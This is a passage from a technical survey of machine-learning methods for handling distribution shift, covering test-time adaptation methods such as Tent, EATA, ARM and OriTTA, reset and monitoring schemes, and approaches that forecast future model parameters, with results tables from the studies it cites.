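where p_c(xᵢ) is the predicted probability of class c for input xᵢ. With two classes, the entropy is 0.69 for a 50–50 prediction, 0.61 for 70–30 and 0.33 for 90–10. Tent takes one gradient step per batch to lower this loss and leaves all other weights alone.

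Making the model more confident can also make it more accurate because all inputs share the same γ and β. If most predictions in a batch lean towards the right class, a change that strengthens them may also improve the uncertain ones. But the loss doesn't use the correct labels. If the model gives an image of a dog a 60% probability of being a cat, reducing the loss on that image pushes the model further towards "cat". A model that assigned every image to the same class with complete certainty would have a loss of zero, the lowest possible.

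EATA, from 2022, adds safeguards. It learns only from inputs whose predictions have low entropy, skips those whose predictions resemble the recent average, and penalizes changes to parameters that mattered for the original task.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, August 2026) compared the three methods on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to CIFAR-10 photographs at five levels of severity. Each of the 75 resulting conditions has 10,000 images. The methods started afresh in every condition and received 200 images at a time.

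| Severity | No adaptation | New statistics only | Tent | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 88.3% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% | 86.6% |
| 4 | 67.6% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 83.5% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% | 79.7% |

Tent improved accuracy by an average of 13.3 percentage points over the unadapted model. New statistics alone improved it by 12.2 points, so the entropy loss added only about one point. Tent's gains were largest for noise, at 28 points, and smallest for weather effects such as snow and fog, at 5 points. In the hardest condition, severe impulse noise, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 63.7% with new statistics and to 67.0% with Tent.

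Each method did worse than no adaptation in six or seven of the 75 conditions. These were mostly very mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the original model was right at least 90% of the time. The losses were small (Tent lost 1.1 points at the mildest change in brightness, for example), but they can matter if most inputs are ordinary. If Tent lost 1.1 points on ordinary batches and gained 24.9 on severely corrupted ones, about 4% of batches would have to be severely corrupted for it to break even.

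EATA performed almost identically to new statistics alone. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that its filter for reliable inputs left little to learn from, but its filter for repeated predictions is a more likely cause. They set that filter to skip any input whose prediction had a cosine similarity above 0.05 with the running average. If that average is spread evenly over ten classes, even a fully confident prediction has a similarity of about 0.32, so the filter would reject nearly every input. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well EATA works with a suitable threshold.

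### Test-time training

Test-time training, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2020, avoids learning from the model's own guesses. It gives the network a second task whose answers need no human labels, such as telling how far a program has rotated an image:

1. During ordinary training, the network learns to classify images and to recognize rotations by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, using mostly the same features for both tasks.
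2. In use, the program rotates each new image itself, so it knows the correct angle.
3. It updates the shared features to reduce the error on the rotation task.
4. The network classifies the original image with the updated features.

A wrong class prediction therefore doesn't feed into the update. But the update helps only if better rotation estimates go along with better classification, which depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on corruptions that were absent from training. On CIFAR-10-C, it raised accuracy on the worst corruption from 49.6% to 66.6%. On Tiny ImageNet-C, which has more classes, worst-case accuracy rose only from 19.3% to 19.7%, and average accuracy stayed at 41.4%. Predicting rotation would be a poor task for images of cells under a microscope, which have no upright position. The method also requires control over the original training, so a developer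 can't simply add it to a finished model.

### Training a model to adapt

The methods so far apply a hand-designed adaptation rule, and the main training objective doesn't consider how well the model will work after that rule has changed it. Adaptive risk minimization (ARM), the method of Zhang and colleagues, includes the adaptation in training by simulating the arrival of a new domain at every step:

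1. Pick a training domain at random, such as one writer.
2. Draw K labeled examples from it.
3. Apply the adaptation rule, which may have parameters φ of its own, to the inputs without their labels. This changes the model's parameters from θ to θ′.
4. Predict the K labels with θ′ and compute the loss.
5. Update θ and φ to reduce that loss, and return to step 1.

Step 4 computes the loss after adaptation, so training favors parameters that work well once the model has adapted, even if they work badly before.

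The simplest version, ARM-BN, recomputes normalization statistics. Unlike ordinary batch normalization, it draws each training batch from a single domain and uses statistics from the new inputs after deployment. Zhang notes that it takes only a few extra lines of code. ARM-CML uses a second network to summarize each input as a vector, then gives the classifier the average vector as an extra input. ARM-LL learns a loss function that needs no labels and takes a gradient step on it.

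The main test on handwriting used 35 writers who were absent from training.

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the worst writer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 80.1% | 62.9% |
| Group DRO | 74.4% | 58.1% |
| ERM with new statistics | 81.1% | 66.9% |
| Test-time training | 83.4% | 64.1% |
| ARM-CML | 85.7% | 67.8% |
| ARM-LL | 85.6% | 69.6% |
| ARM-BN | 85.7% | 72.6% |

ARM-BN adapts in the same way as ERM with new statistics, so its 5.7-point advantage for the worst writer comes from its training. Mixing writers within each training batch removed most of ARM-CML's benefit, reducing its average accuracy to 81.5%. Group DRO did worse than ERM even for the worst writer, as it had on photographs from new wildlife cameras.

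A large batch isn't always necessary. Zhang and colleagues gave models trained on batches of 50 one image at a time and updated the statistics after each. Accuracy came close to its usual level within 10 images on rotated digits and within 25 on Tiny ImageNet-C.

According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the published version of the study reports gains of 1 to 4 points over earlier methods on several image tasks. The benefit depends on having training domains that resemble those the model will meet later. A handwriting database may contain hundreds of writers, but a developer with data from two hospitals can simulate very few kinds of new hospital.

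### Fine-tuning on a few labels

Labels make it possible to correct for a change in the relation between input and output, which unlabeled data cannot reveal. Even labels for ten randomly chosen cases can expose a drastic change. If a model used to be wrong on 10% of cases and now gets nine of those ten wrong, chance is extremely unlikely to be the explanation. But if the relation has changed for only 5% of cases, a random sample of ten will include none of them about 60% of the time.

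The number of labels limits how much of the model a developer can safely change. Twenty labels may be enough to adjust a decision threshold, but a full network could memorize them without learning anything about the new domain. Refitting only the last layer or a small added component is usually better. In the tumor study by Koh and colleagues, one labeled slide from the new hospital produced a large gain, but a single slide yields many labeled patches.

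Fine-tuning on a new domain can also make a model worse on the old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, prove for a simplified one-layer transformer that fine-tuning can either worsen or improve performance on the original data. Fine-tuning kept strengthening the model's attention to the correct features of that data, but interference from incorrect features could grow or shrink depending on the shift. A developer should also test the new version on old data, and can mix old examples into the fine-tuning set if accuracy there falls.

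### Small batches and long runs of one class

Most laboratory tests use large, well-mixed batches of data, but a wildlife camera may film the same herd for an hour, and a phone app may receive one photograph at a time.

When images are well mixed, moderately small batches reduce accuracy only slightly. In a test on six corruptions, Guha Majumdar and Saha found that new statistics raised accuracy from 68.5% for the unadapted model to 82.3% with 32 images per batch and 83.6% with 512. Tent peaked at 85.1% with 128 images and fell to 84.8% with 512. Larger batches give better statistics but fewer updates. For 10,000 images, Tent takes 313 steps with batches of 32 and 20 with batches of 512.

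Adapting to single images is much harder. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested methods on severely corrupted ImageNet photographs, given to the model one at a time. Tent's accuracy averaged 24.1% over the 15 corruptions and was only 1.5% in fog. Several recent methods were designed for such conditions, but some of them collapsed to predicting only a few classes in up to two thirds of 100 runs on the foggy images.

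Their own method, OriTTA, relies on the network's fixed last layer rather than on estimates from the current batch. This layer divides the feature space into regions, one per class, and corruption moves an image's features but not the regions. Before release, a program creates one artificial image per class that the model confidently assigns to that class, then uses these images and the last layer to calculate an ideal point for each class. In use, OriTTA moves an image's features towards the ideal point of the predicted class, but only if they are already fairly close. It averaged 49.6%, reached 59.0% in fog, and never collapsed in the 100 runs.

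### Model collapse and resets

Collapse can start from a small imbalance. Suppose Tent could change only one offset, and increasing it raised the score of "dog" relative to "cat" for all images. In a batch of 100 images, the model favours "dog" for 60 and "cat", equally strongly, for 40. Each dog prediction pushes the offset up and each cat prediction pushes it down, so overall the offset rises. This weakens the cat predictions, and after enough steps the model labels all 100 images as dogs, even if all its original predictions were right. A real network has many scales and offsets, and adjusting them can separate the classes instead, so collapse doesn't always happen.

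The risk grows with time because each update builds on the errors of the last. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse over 256 batches, and Tent's accuracy on one type of noise rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when that noise returned. Results differ on much longer streams. Corrupted input, whether accidental or deliberate, can also mislead an adapting model because it learns from whatever it receives.

RDumb, a method that Press and colleagues proposed in 2023, limits the damage by restoring the original model at fixed intervals, for example every 1,000 steps. But a scheduled reset can come too late to stop a collapse, or can needlessly erase useful adaptation. Accuracy also drops after each reset and stays lower until the model has adapted again.

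Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, base the decision on the model's predictions. Their method averages the raw class scores over a batch, converts the averages to probabilities p̂, and computes

C = Σ_c p̂_c log p̂_c.

With 1,000 classes, C is about −6.9 if the probabilities are equal and 0 if one class has all the probability. When C rises above its own moving average, the method resets the layers closest to the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. The method resets more layers the further C is above the average. A penalty then pulls the parameters that mattered most for earlier data back towards their accumulated values.

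The table gives accuracy on long streams of ImageNet photographs in which one corruption gradually replaces another. ETA is EATA without its penalty on changes to important parameters, and ROID repeatedly mixes the adapted model's weights with the original ones.

| Method | Easy stream | Medium stream | Hard stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ETA | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
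| ETA, fixed resets | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA, resets by Lim and colleagues | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID, fixed resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID, resets by Lim and colleagues | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

Resets matter most on the hard stream, where ETA without them is worse than no adaptation. The timing of resets also matters. When Lim and colleagues made the length of each corruption unpredictable, fixed resets slightly lowered ROID's accuracy on one version of the hard stream, from 16.5% to 16.0%, while their own reset method raised it to 21.6%. They tuned their settings on a small part of the hard benchmark, which may favor their method on that benchmark.

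Even the best of these ResNet-50 models misclassifies almost four out of five images on the hard stream, so a system in such conditions should probably stop and ask for help. Starting with a better model can also improve accuracy as much as adaptation does. A vision transformer without adaptation scored 54.9% on the easy stream, more than the best adapted ResNet-50, and 41.7% on the medium one.

A stream that contains only dogs can look like a collapse. Comparing C with its recent average helps, because a long run of dogs also raises the average. OriTTA, by Hwang and colleagues, uses a more direct check. It stores one image for each class the model has predicted, with artificial images for the other classes, and periodically reclassifies them. With ten classes, a healthy model should give the stored images about ten different labels, whatever the stream currently contains. If it labels six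 of the ten as dogs, something has probably gone wrong, and OriTTA can restore the original weights.

### Adaptation under time pressure

Researchers usually let a method finish adapting before the next batch arrives. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) tested nine methods on corrupted ImageNet photographs under three kinds of time pressure. In the first, batches arrive at a fixed rate and the system misses some while it is busy. In the second, a prediction loses value the longer a user waits for it. The third limits the total extra computing time, and the model stops adapting when that time runs out.

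An unadapted ResNet-50 took 39 milliseconds to process a batch of 64 images. Using new statistics raised this to 41, Tent to 97 and SAR, the slowest method, to 195. Tent and SAR spend almost all of the extra time computing the update after the prediction, which delays the next batch.

When batches arrive at a fixed rate, useful accuracy is the share of batches the model processes times its accuracy on those batches. The table shows results when batches arrive about as fast as the unadapted model can process them.

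| Method | Batches processed | Accuracy on those batches | Useful accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| New statistics only | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 41.2% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
| ETA | 41.0% | 45.6% | 18.7% |
| CMF | 25.1% | 46.0% | 11.5% |

CMF was the most accurate method on 10 of the 15 corruptions without a time limit, but it lost 211 of the 240 timed comparisons. ETA won 103 of them, though it never came first without a time limit. The correlation between timed and untimed rankings averaged −0.19 at this arrival rate and 0.97 when batches arrived a quarter as fast. Operators can therefore rely on ordinary accuracy rankings if they have plenty of spare capacity, but not if their systems are nearly at their limit.

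Waiting users penalize slow methods even more. Sreeram and colleagues multiply accuracy by

1 / (1 + d/(T − λ)),

where d is the extra delay, λ is the normal processing time, and T is the response time at which a prediction loses half its value. If λ is 40 milliseconds and T is 50, an extra delay of 58 milliseconds reduces the value to about 15%. ETA's accuracy of 48.4% then counts as only 7.2%.

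The budget test showed that stopping adaptation partway can destroy a model's accuracy. Given one second of extra computing time, gradient-based methods typically used it up after about 20 of 781 batches, and their models stayed frozen from then on. All but one fell to an accuracy of 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Sreeram and colleagues explain that the new normalization statistics had not had time to settle. The exception, SHOT-IM, keeps the original statistics and stayed at 32.2%. An operator who wants to stop adapting should therefore test the frozen version first or go back to the original model.

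The best-performing methods also differed between a graphics card and a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. All methods ran with their default settings. Tuning might change some rankings, but it can't help a method that misses most of its batches.

### Monitoring an adapting model

As a model adapts, it gradually becomes different from the version its developer tested. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* points out that adaptation can erase abilities the developer verified before release. A warning system therefore has to monitor the current version, usually without labels.

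Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extend a statistical alarm to this case. The alarm goes off when the average error rate since release is almost certainly higher than the original error rate plus a tolerance. A model's uncertainty, defined as 1 minus its highest class probability, takes the place of the missing labels:

1. Keep a set of labeled examples from the original distribution (1,000 in their tests).
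2. After each update, run the adapted model on these examples and find the uncertainty threshold that best separates its wrong answers from its right ones.
3. Record the share of new inputs whose uncertainty exceeds the threshold, and average these shares over time.
4. Subtract the share of original examples on which the original model was uncertain but right.
5. Subtract a margin for sampling error, and compare the result with the highest plausible original error rate plus the tolerance.

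Suppose the original error rate was 10%, and the original model was uncertain but right on 7% of the examples. If 35% of new inputs now exceed the threshold, the error rate is probably at least 28%. A tolerance of 5 points puts the limit at 15%, so the alarm goes off unless the margins for sampling error are larger than 13 points.

In their tests, the chance of ever raising a false alarm was at most 20%, however long the monitoring lasted. This guarantee assumes that the share of inputs the threshold wrongly flags rises, from the original data to the new data, by no more than the share of errors it misses. Schirmer and colleagues found that this assumption usually held after a short initial period, but checking it requires labels.

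The alarm stayed silent on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on satellite images from later years, where the error rate rose but remained within the tolerance. It went off within 25 steps under severe noise. It also detected a collapse that the researchers had caused by making Tent's steps too large. The uncertainty measure works even though a collapsed model can be very confident, probably because of step 2. Such a model gets almost all of the original examples wrong, so the best threshold flags nearly everything.

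Because the alarm tracks the average error rate since release, a long period of low error can hide a recent failure. If the error rate is 10% for 100 batches and then jumps to 40%, the average reaches 15% after 20 more batches. After 1,000 batches at 10%, it takes 200 more. The alarm can also miss a concept shift that leaves the model as confident as before, so an operator still needs some fresh labels.

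### Natural shifts

Artificial corruptions suit these methods because such corruptions change an image's appearance without changing its label. Natural shifts can change more than appearance. Turnbull, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts*, used three collections of photographs, training models to recognize seven expressions in one collection and testing them on another. The collections differ in the people they show and in how the images were gathered and labeled.

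| Training data and new data | No adaptation | Tent | SHOT | T3A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet to RAF-DB | 72.2% | 74.8% | 70.5% | 74.3% |
| AffectNet to FERPlus | 58.8% | 60.1% | 58.5% | 66.3% |
| RAF-DB to AffectNet | 49.5% | 49.0% | 56.5% | 49.1% |
| RAF-DB to FERPlus | 74.5% | 74.9% | 60.3% | 75.6% |
| FERPlus to AffectNet | 41.8% | 39.7% | 53.2% | 43.2% |
| FERPlus to RAF-DB | 81.0% | 80.4% | 67.1% | 79.8% |

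SHOT keeps the last layer fixed and retrains the features, using the model's own predictions as provisional labels. T3A keeps the features fixed and replaces the last layer's description of each class with an average that includes new examples that the model classifies confidently. SHOT produced both the largest gain, 11.3 points, and the largest loss, 14.3. Turnbull and colleagues also tested three models trained on two collections each. Over all nine moves, Tent gained an average of 0.6 points, T3A gained 0.3 and SHOT lost 2.2.

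The type of network may explain part of the contrast with Tent's 13.3 points on CIFAR-10-C. Turnbull and colleagues used vision transformers, which normalize each image separately, so Tent could adjust the scales and offsets but not use new batch statistics, which had supplied most of its gain on CIFAR-10-C. Different labeling habits are another obstacle. If two groups of annotators disagree about what counts as fear, a model can't learn from unlabeled photographs which convention to follow.

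Turnbull and colleagues conclude that Tent works best when the new labels are cleaner than the old ones, SHOT when they are noisier, and T3A when the collections differ most. The study covers only three collections, so these conclusions need further testing before they can guide the choice of method. SHOT also pushes the model to spread its predictions over all the classes, which could do harm when some expressions are much more common than others. It lost 23.2 points even when the model was trained on RAF-DB and tested on new photographs from the same collection, so a method needs a trial on ordinary data as much as on shifted data.

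### Language models

Language models can adapt through the text they receive as well as through their parameters. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates methods that change a system's state, such as its parameters, prompts or memory, from methods that use more computation on an answer. It places retrieval and tool use mainly in the second group. For distribution shift, it also matters whether a method brings in new information about the domain.

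Worked examples in a prompt can adapt a model. A company can show a model five customer messages with the correct categories and then ask it to categorize a sixth. Because the examples are labeled, they can convey a changed rule, such as a new definition of "urgent". Tent could not learn such a rule because it adapts using only the unlabeled messages. The adaptation from worked examples lasts only while they remain in the prompt.

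The model must still recognize which examples are relevant, and a shift can interfere with that. In the simplified transformer of Deng and colleagues, the prediction is a weighted average of the answers in the prompt. For ten equally common kinds of input, the weight on the examples of the right kind is

exp(α) / [exp(α) + Σ exp(β)],

where α is the attention score for the right kind and the sum covers the scores β for the nine others. If α is 5 and each β is 0, the right kind gets 94% of the weight. If the new inputs have nothing in common with those in training, all ten scores are 0 and each kind gets 10%. The model then averages unrelated answers and does no better than guessing, although the prompt contains the correct answer.

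Small shifts did little harm in this analysis, but some larger ones led to failure even when the new inputs combined familiar features. The theory covers a single layer and a simple numerical task, but Deng and colleagues report that experiments with deeper transformers and BERT, an older language model, support its main conclusions. The tabular model TabPFN had a related weakness with small groups. Developers should therefore test a set of examples on inputs from a held-out domain as well as on inputs like the examples.

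Retrieval gives a model current facts by searching a collection of documents and adding the most relevant passages to the prompt. For the question about Messi's team, a recent article can correct an outdated answer without any training, and the operator can keep the system current by updating the collection. But if the search finds the right passage 90% of the time and the model uses it correctly 95% of the time, only about 86% of questions get a correct answer from the documents. In the other cases, the model may fall back on what it learned in training. An old article can also rank above a new one, so the search should take dates into account.

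Test-time training for language models updates some parameters during use, often in a small added component. Niu and colleagues describe one approach, which samples several answers to the same question and trains the model towards the most common one. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model is right 60% of the time, and its samples are independent. The majority of nine samples is right about 73% of the time, so training on it tends to help. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time, and training tends to reinforce the mistake, which is also a weakness of Tent.

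Feedback from outside the model can break the loop. For example, a coding assistant can run its program and learn from failed tests, though the tests have to cover what the user wants. A lasting update also affects later questions, including those from other users, so the operator needs a way to undo it. Examples and retrieved passages are easier to control, because removing them from the prompt restores the model's original behavior.

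## Anticipation: modelling how the data will change

A model can adapt to a shift only after data from the new distribution arrive. Anticipation prepares the model earlier by learning how past data changed and projecting that change forward. In ordinary prediction tasks, the goal is temporal generalization, which means performing well on data from after the training period. The developer has a series of dated datasets and must produce a model for a future period without seeing any data from it.

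### Extrapolating a model's parameters

The most direct approach treats a model's parameters as a point that moves through time. Training one model per period gives a series of points, and a straight line through the last two gives a forecast:

θ̃ = θₜ + α · (θₜ − θₜ₋Δ)/Δ.

Here θₜ is the latest model, Δ is the time between the two models, and α sets how far along the line to go. Madaan and colleagues derive this as a first-order Taylor approximation, which ignores any bend in the path. If a parameter was 2.0 last year and is 2.3 this year, α = 1 gives a forecast of 2.6 for next year. With α = 0, the forecast stays at the latest value, 2.3. A negative α moves the forecast back towards the older model, so α = −0.5 gives 2.15, the average of the two values.

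Anticipation can work very well when the change is regular. In one example, points are scattered evenly in all directions around a center, and a straight line through the center separates two classes. The line turns by 18 degrees each period, so in the next period the latest model's line is 18 degrees off and misclassifies 10% of the points. Extrapolating from the last two models reduces the error to about 1.6 degrees, or 0.9% of the points.

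The forecast gets worse further ahead because the parameters move along a circle, while the extrapolation continues in a straight line. Five periods ahead, the extrapolated boundary is 39 degrees off and misclassifies 22% of the points. That is still better than the latest model, which misclassifies half of them, but a method that had learned the shape of the path could do much better.

### Learning the shape of the path

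DRAIN (Bai and colleagues, 2023) trains a recurrent network to generate each period's parameters from those of earlier periods. Koodos (2024) models the parameters as changing continuously, so it can also handle datasets that arrive at irregular intervals. In *FreKoo++* (2026), Yu, Yang and colleagues compared both with their own method and two simple baselines. The table gives error rates on later data.

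| Data | All past data | Latest period only | DRAIN | Koodos | FreKoo++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating crescents, regular intervals | 22.4% | 14.9% | 3.2% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Rotating crescents, irregular intervals | 13.5% | 55.7% | 53.2% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| Rotating digits, regular intervals | 18.6% | 17.2% | 7.5% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Rotating digits, irregular intervals | 6.6% | 74.2% | 59.1% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
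| Yearbook portraits, irregular intervals | 8.6% | 11.3% | 10.5% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| News popularity, regular intervals | 33.8% | 36.0% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 31.1% |

DRAIN assumes equal time steps, and its advantage on the rotating data disappeared when the intervals were irregular. The irregular tests also required forecasts further ahead, so timing was not the only difference. On the yearbook portraits and the news data, whose changes were not generated by a fixed rule, DRAIN did worse than a single model trained on all past data. The newer methods still came out ahead there, but by a few points rather than the large margins in some rotation tests.

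FreKoo++ describes the path of the parameters, in a compressed form z, as a sum of components:

z(t) = Σₖ bₖ · exp((σₖ + iωₖ)t).

The frequency ωₖ lets a component repeat, as with the seasons, and σₖ determines whether it grows or fades. The method extrapolates the persistent components and holds the short-lived ones at their latest value, because projecting noise forward would amplify it. Extrapolating growth is also risky. If a component is constant but its estimated growth is 10% per period, the forecast after ten periods is 2.6 times the true value. Yu and colleagues therefore penalize growth during training, and prove that if no component grows, a bound on the forecast error rises only in proportion to the forecast horizon.

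All methods that generate a complete set of parameters are limited by how many parameters they must train. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* measured this number on DistilBERT, a small language model, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a correction to each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices. On its own, this required 225,026 trainable parameters. Forecasting the corrections with DRAIN raised the number to 116 million, and with Koodos to 466 million.

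Their own method, LoTiC, writes the correction at time t as

ΔW(t) = B · Fₜ · A.

The thin matrices B and A are the same in every period, and only the small square matrix Fₜ changes. For a 768-by-768 weight matrix with thin matrices of width 8, B and A have 12,288 entries together and Fₜ has 64. LoTiC needed only 1,152 more parameters than LoRA for all of DistilBERT. In its main version, Fₜ is the matrix exponential exp(tW), where W is a learned matrix. In two dimensions, a suitable W makes Fₜ a rotation that advances by 18 degrees per period, and the formula continues this rotation indefinitely.

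LoTiC is the method mentioned earlier that had an error rate of 0.6% on rotating crescents with DistilBERT. The crescents turned 18 degrees at each step. LoTiC trained on 15 steps and had to classify points from the next five. With larger language models, its error rate was 2.4% at 0.6 billion parameters and 0.9% at 8 billion. Koodos with DistilBERT had an error rate of 11.9%. It was accurate one step ahead, but after that its boundary nearly stopped turning.

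This test suits LoTiC unusually well, because the matrix exponential can represent steady rotation. The exponential also helped on real data. The error rate on yearbook portraits was 9.3%, compared with 12.9% when a recurrent network generated Fₜ and 13.8% for LoRA without any change over time. Letting B or A vary instead of Fₜ raised the error to between 33% and 52%.

### A test against the latest model

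A forecast is useful only if it beats the model a developer would otherwise deploy, which is often the latest one. Madaan and colleagues tested this on several tasks where the change is not artificial. They trained language models of 70 million and 770 million parameters on news from 2012 to 2016, month by month, both to predict text and to write summaries. The other four tasks came from Wild-Time, a benchmark of shifts over time that Yao and colleagues, including Finn, published in 2022:

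- telling the recorded gender of high-school seniors from yearbook portraits, from 1930 to 2013;
- sorting news headlines by topic, from 2012 to 2018;
- predicting the subject of scientific papers from their titles, from 2007 to 2022;
- classifying land use in satellite images, from 2002 to 2017.

In each period, the researchers fine-tuned the previous model on the new data and saved the result. A forecasting method could use the saved models but no future data, even to choose settings. For example, they chose α by testing which value gave the best model for the current period when forecasting from one period earlier, then used that value for the real forecast.

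The table shows average accuracy over the following ten years for the portraits, three for the headlines, and six for the paper titles and satellite images.

| Method | Portraits | Headlines | Paper titles | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 92.6% | 70.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% |
| Latest model with smaller parameters | 92.6% | 70.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% |
| Average of past models | 87.3% | 68.8% | 41.1% | 28.6% |
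| Straight-line extrapolation | 81.8% | 66.3% | 40.7% | 12.5% |
| One model trained on all past data | 92.1% | 69.4% | 42.8% | 32.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.4% | 67.6% | 40.6% | 30.8% |
| EWC | 92.8% | 70.1% | 43.2% | 18.0% |

No method consistently beat the latest model. EWC, which penalizes changes to parameters that mattered for earlier data, was 0.2 points better on the portraits but 14 points worse on the satellite images. Extrapolation was worse than the latest model on all four tasks. It also did worse on news summaries over the next two years, with a perplexity of 9.27 compared with 7.58 for the latest model.

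Scaling down the latest model's parameters was the only change that reliably did no harm. Multiplying every parameter of the smaller language model by about 0.957 slightly improved its predictions of later news. Madaan and colleagues explain that parameters grow as fine-tuning continues, which tends to make a model overconfident. Shrinking them reduces that confidence but does not forecast how the data will change.

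The researchers also chose α using validation data from the future months of the summarization task. The best value varied from month to month and was often below one. Sometimes it was negative, which means that a step back towards an older model worked best. They searched only values from −1 to 1, so they could not have found a best value above one, and the negative values are therefore stronger evidence against extrapolation than the values merely below one.

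### Why the best step can be small or negative

Random error in the saved models is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose a parameter's ideal value really does rise by d every period, in a perfectly straight line. Each trained model misses the ideal value by an independent random error with standard deviation s. For one step ahead, the expected squared error of the forecast is

(1 − α)² · d² + [(1 + α)² + α²] · s².

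The first term is the part of the trend that the forecast leaves out, and the second is the noise it carries over from the two models. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best step:

α = (d² − s²)/(d² + 2s²).

If the trend per period is five times the noise, the best α is 0.89. At twice the noise it is 0.5, and when the two are equal it is zero, so the latest model is the best choice. For weaker trends, the best α is negative, and with no trend it is −0.5, which averages the last two models and cancels some of their errors. A full step with α = 1 beats the latest model only if the trend is more than twice the noise. So a trend may be too small to use even when it is certain to continue. This problem is separate from the chance of a reversal, which determined the break-even probability in the earlier example of a rising mean.

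Neural networks have a further problem, because different parameters can produce the same function. For example, suppose a network adds the outputs of two units, max(0, w₁x) and max(0, w₂x). With weights of 1 and 3, it outputs 4 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1. Swapping the weights doesn't change the output for any x. But if retraining swapped them while the data stayed the same, extrapolating with α = 1 would give weights of 5 and −1, and the network would output 5 at x = 1 and 1 at x = −1.

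Madaan and colleagues showed the difference with artificial data whose true coefficients followed a smooth curve over time. A linear model has only one best set of coefficients, and extrapolating them worked well. A small neural network fitted each period just as well, but its extrapolated parameters drifted from the right ones.

Starting each model from the previous one reduces this problem by keeping successive models close together. In the news tasks, it produced smooth paths and improved both averaging and extrapolation, compared with starting from the same pretrained model every month. Extrapolating from the last two models still did worse than using the latest model, and so did fitting a single direction of change to the whole series.

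### Averaging past models

Temporal Experts Averaging (TEA), the method of Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, forecasts only how much weight each past model should get:

1. Train a base model on all past data.
2. Fine-tune it on one period at a time, from the latest to the earliest, with a penalty on large changes. The result for each period is an "expert".
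3. Find the few directions in which the experts differ most, and describe each expert by its position along them.
4. Forecast the position of the future period with a standard time-series model.
5. Average the experts' parameters, giving more weight to those closer to the forecast.

If three experts are at distances of 1, 2 and 4 from the forecast, the simplest version of the rule subtracts each distance from the largest. This gives 3, 2 and 0, which normalise to weights of 60%, 40% and 0%. A bad forecast can lead to poor weights, but the parameters still stay within the range of the experts' parameters.

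On seven benchmarks, TEA's average accuracy on future data was 75.8%, compared with 72.7% for a model trained on all past data and 74.1% for the latest expert alone. Averaging the experts equally gave 74.6%, so the forecast added about one point.

Liu and colleagues also shuffled the order of the past periods, which removes any trend. On the yearbook portraits, accuracy fell only from 95.9% to 95.5%, still above the 88.5% of the model trained on all past data, so nearly all of the gain came from averaging rather than anticipation. On the satellite images, shuffling cut the gain from 2.7 points to 1.1.

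Averaging can't continue a trend beyond the past models, which is the opposite weakness to extrapolation. In the rotating-crescent test with DistilBERT, *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* reports an error rate of 21.8% for TEA, compared with 18.5% for ordinary training on all past data.

The same comparison includes real data. The table gives error rates for three approaches. One of them fine-tunes a single model on each period in turn, so it resembles the "latest model" in the tests by Madaan and colleagues.

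| Data and base model | All past data | Fine-tuning in turn | LoTiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits, 0.3 billion parameters | 12.5% | 10.9% | 6.1% |
| Headlines, 0.6 billion | 30.7% | 31.8% | 27.9% |
| Headlines, 8 billion | 19.3% | 19.5% | 19.0% |
| Paper titles, 0.6 billion | 53.2% | 54.5% | 48.4% |
| Paper titles, 8 billion | 43.5% | 41.8% | 42.6% |

These results look better for anticipation than those of Madaan and colleagues, but the tasks differ. LoTiC can train on all past data together, whereas the earlier study allowed only saved models. LoTiC's portrait test also trains on data up to 1969 and tests on every year from 1970 to 2013, so the latest model is decades out of date by the end. Madaan and colleagues updated their model every year. They also left out DRAIN and Koodos because of the compute these methods need for large models, so their negative result applies to simpler forecasts.

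LoTiC's advantage in classification almost disappeared with the largest model, LLaMA-3. This may be because LLaMA-3 was released in 2024, after all the headlines and paper titles in the tests, so its pretraining may already have covered the vocabulary of the "future" years. LoTiC did improve the same model's continuations of news articles, raising a score for overlap with the real text from 12.2 to 14.3. The case for forecasting parameters is stronger when updates are rare and the history is long than when a developer can retrain regularly, where it is weak unless the change is fast and regular.

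### Agents that forecast their environment

An agent can avoid extrapolating its own parameters by forecasting the conditions it will face. This is the approach of LILAC (lifelong latent actor-critic), the algorithm of Xie and colleagues for environments whose hidden parameters z change from one episode to the next:

1. After an episode, an inference network estimates z from the record τ of states, actions and rewards.
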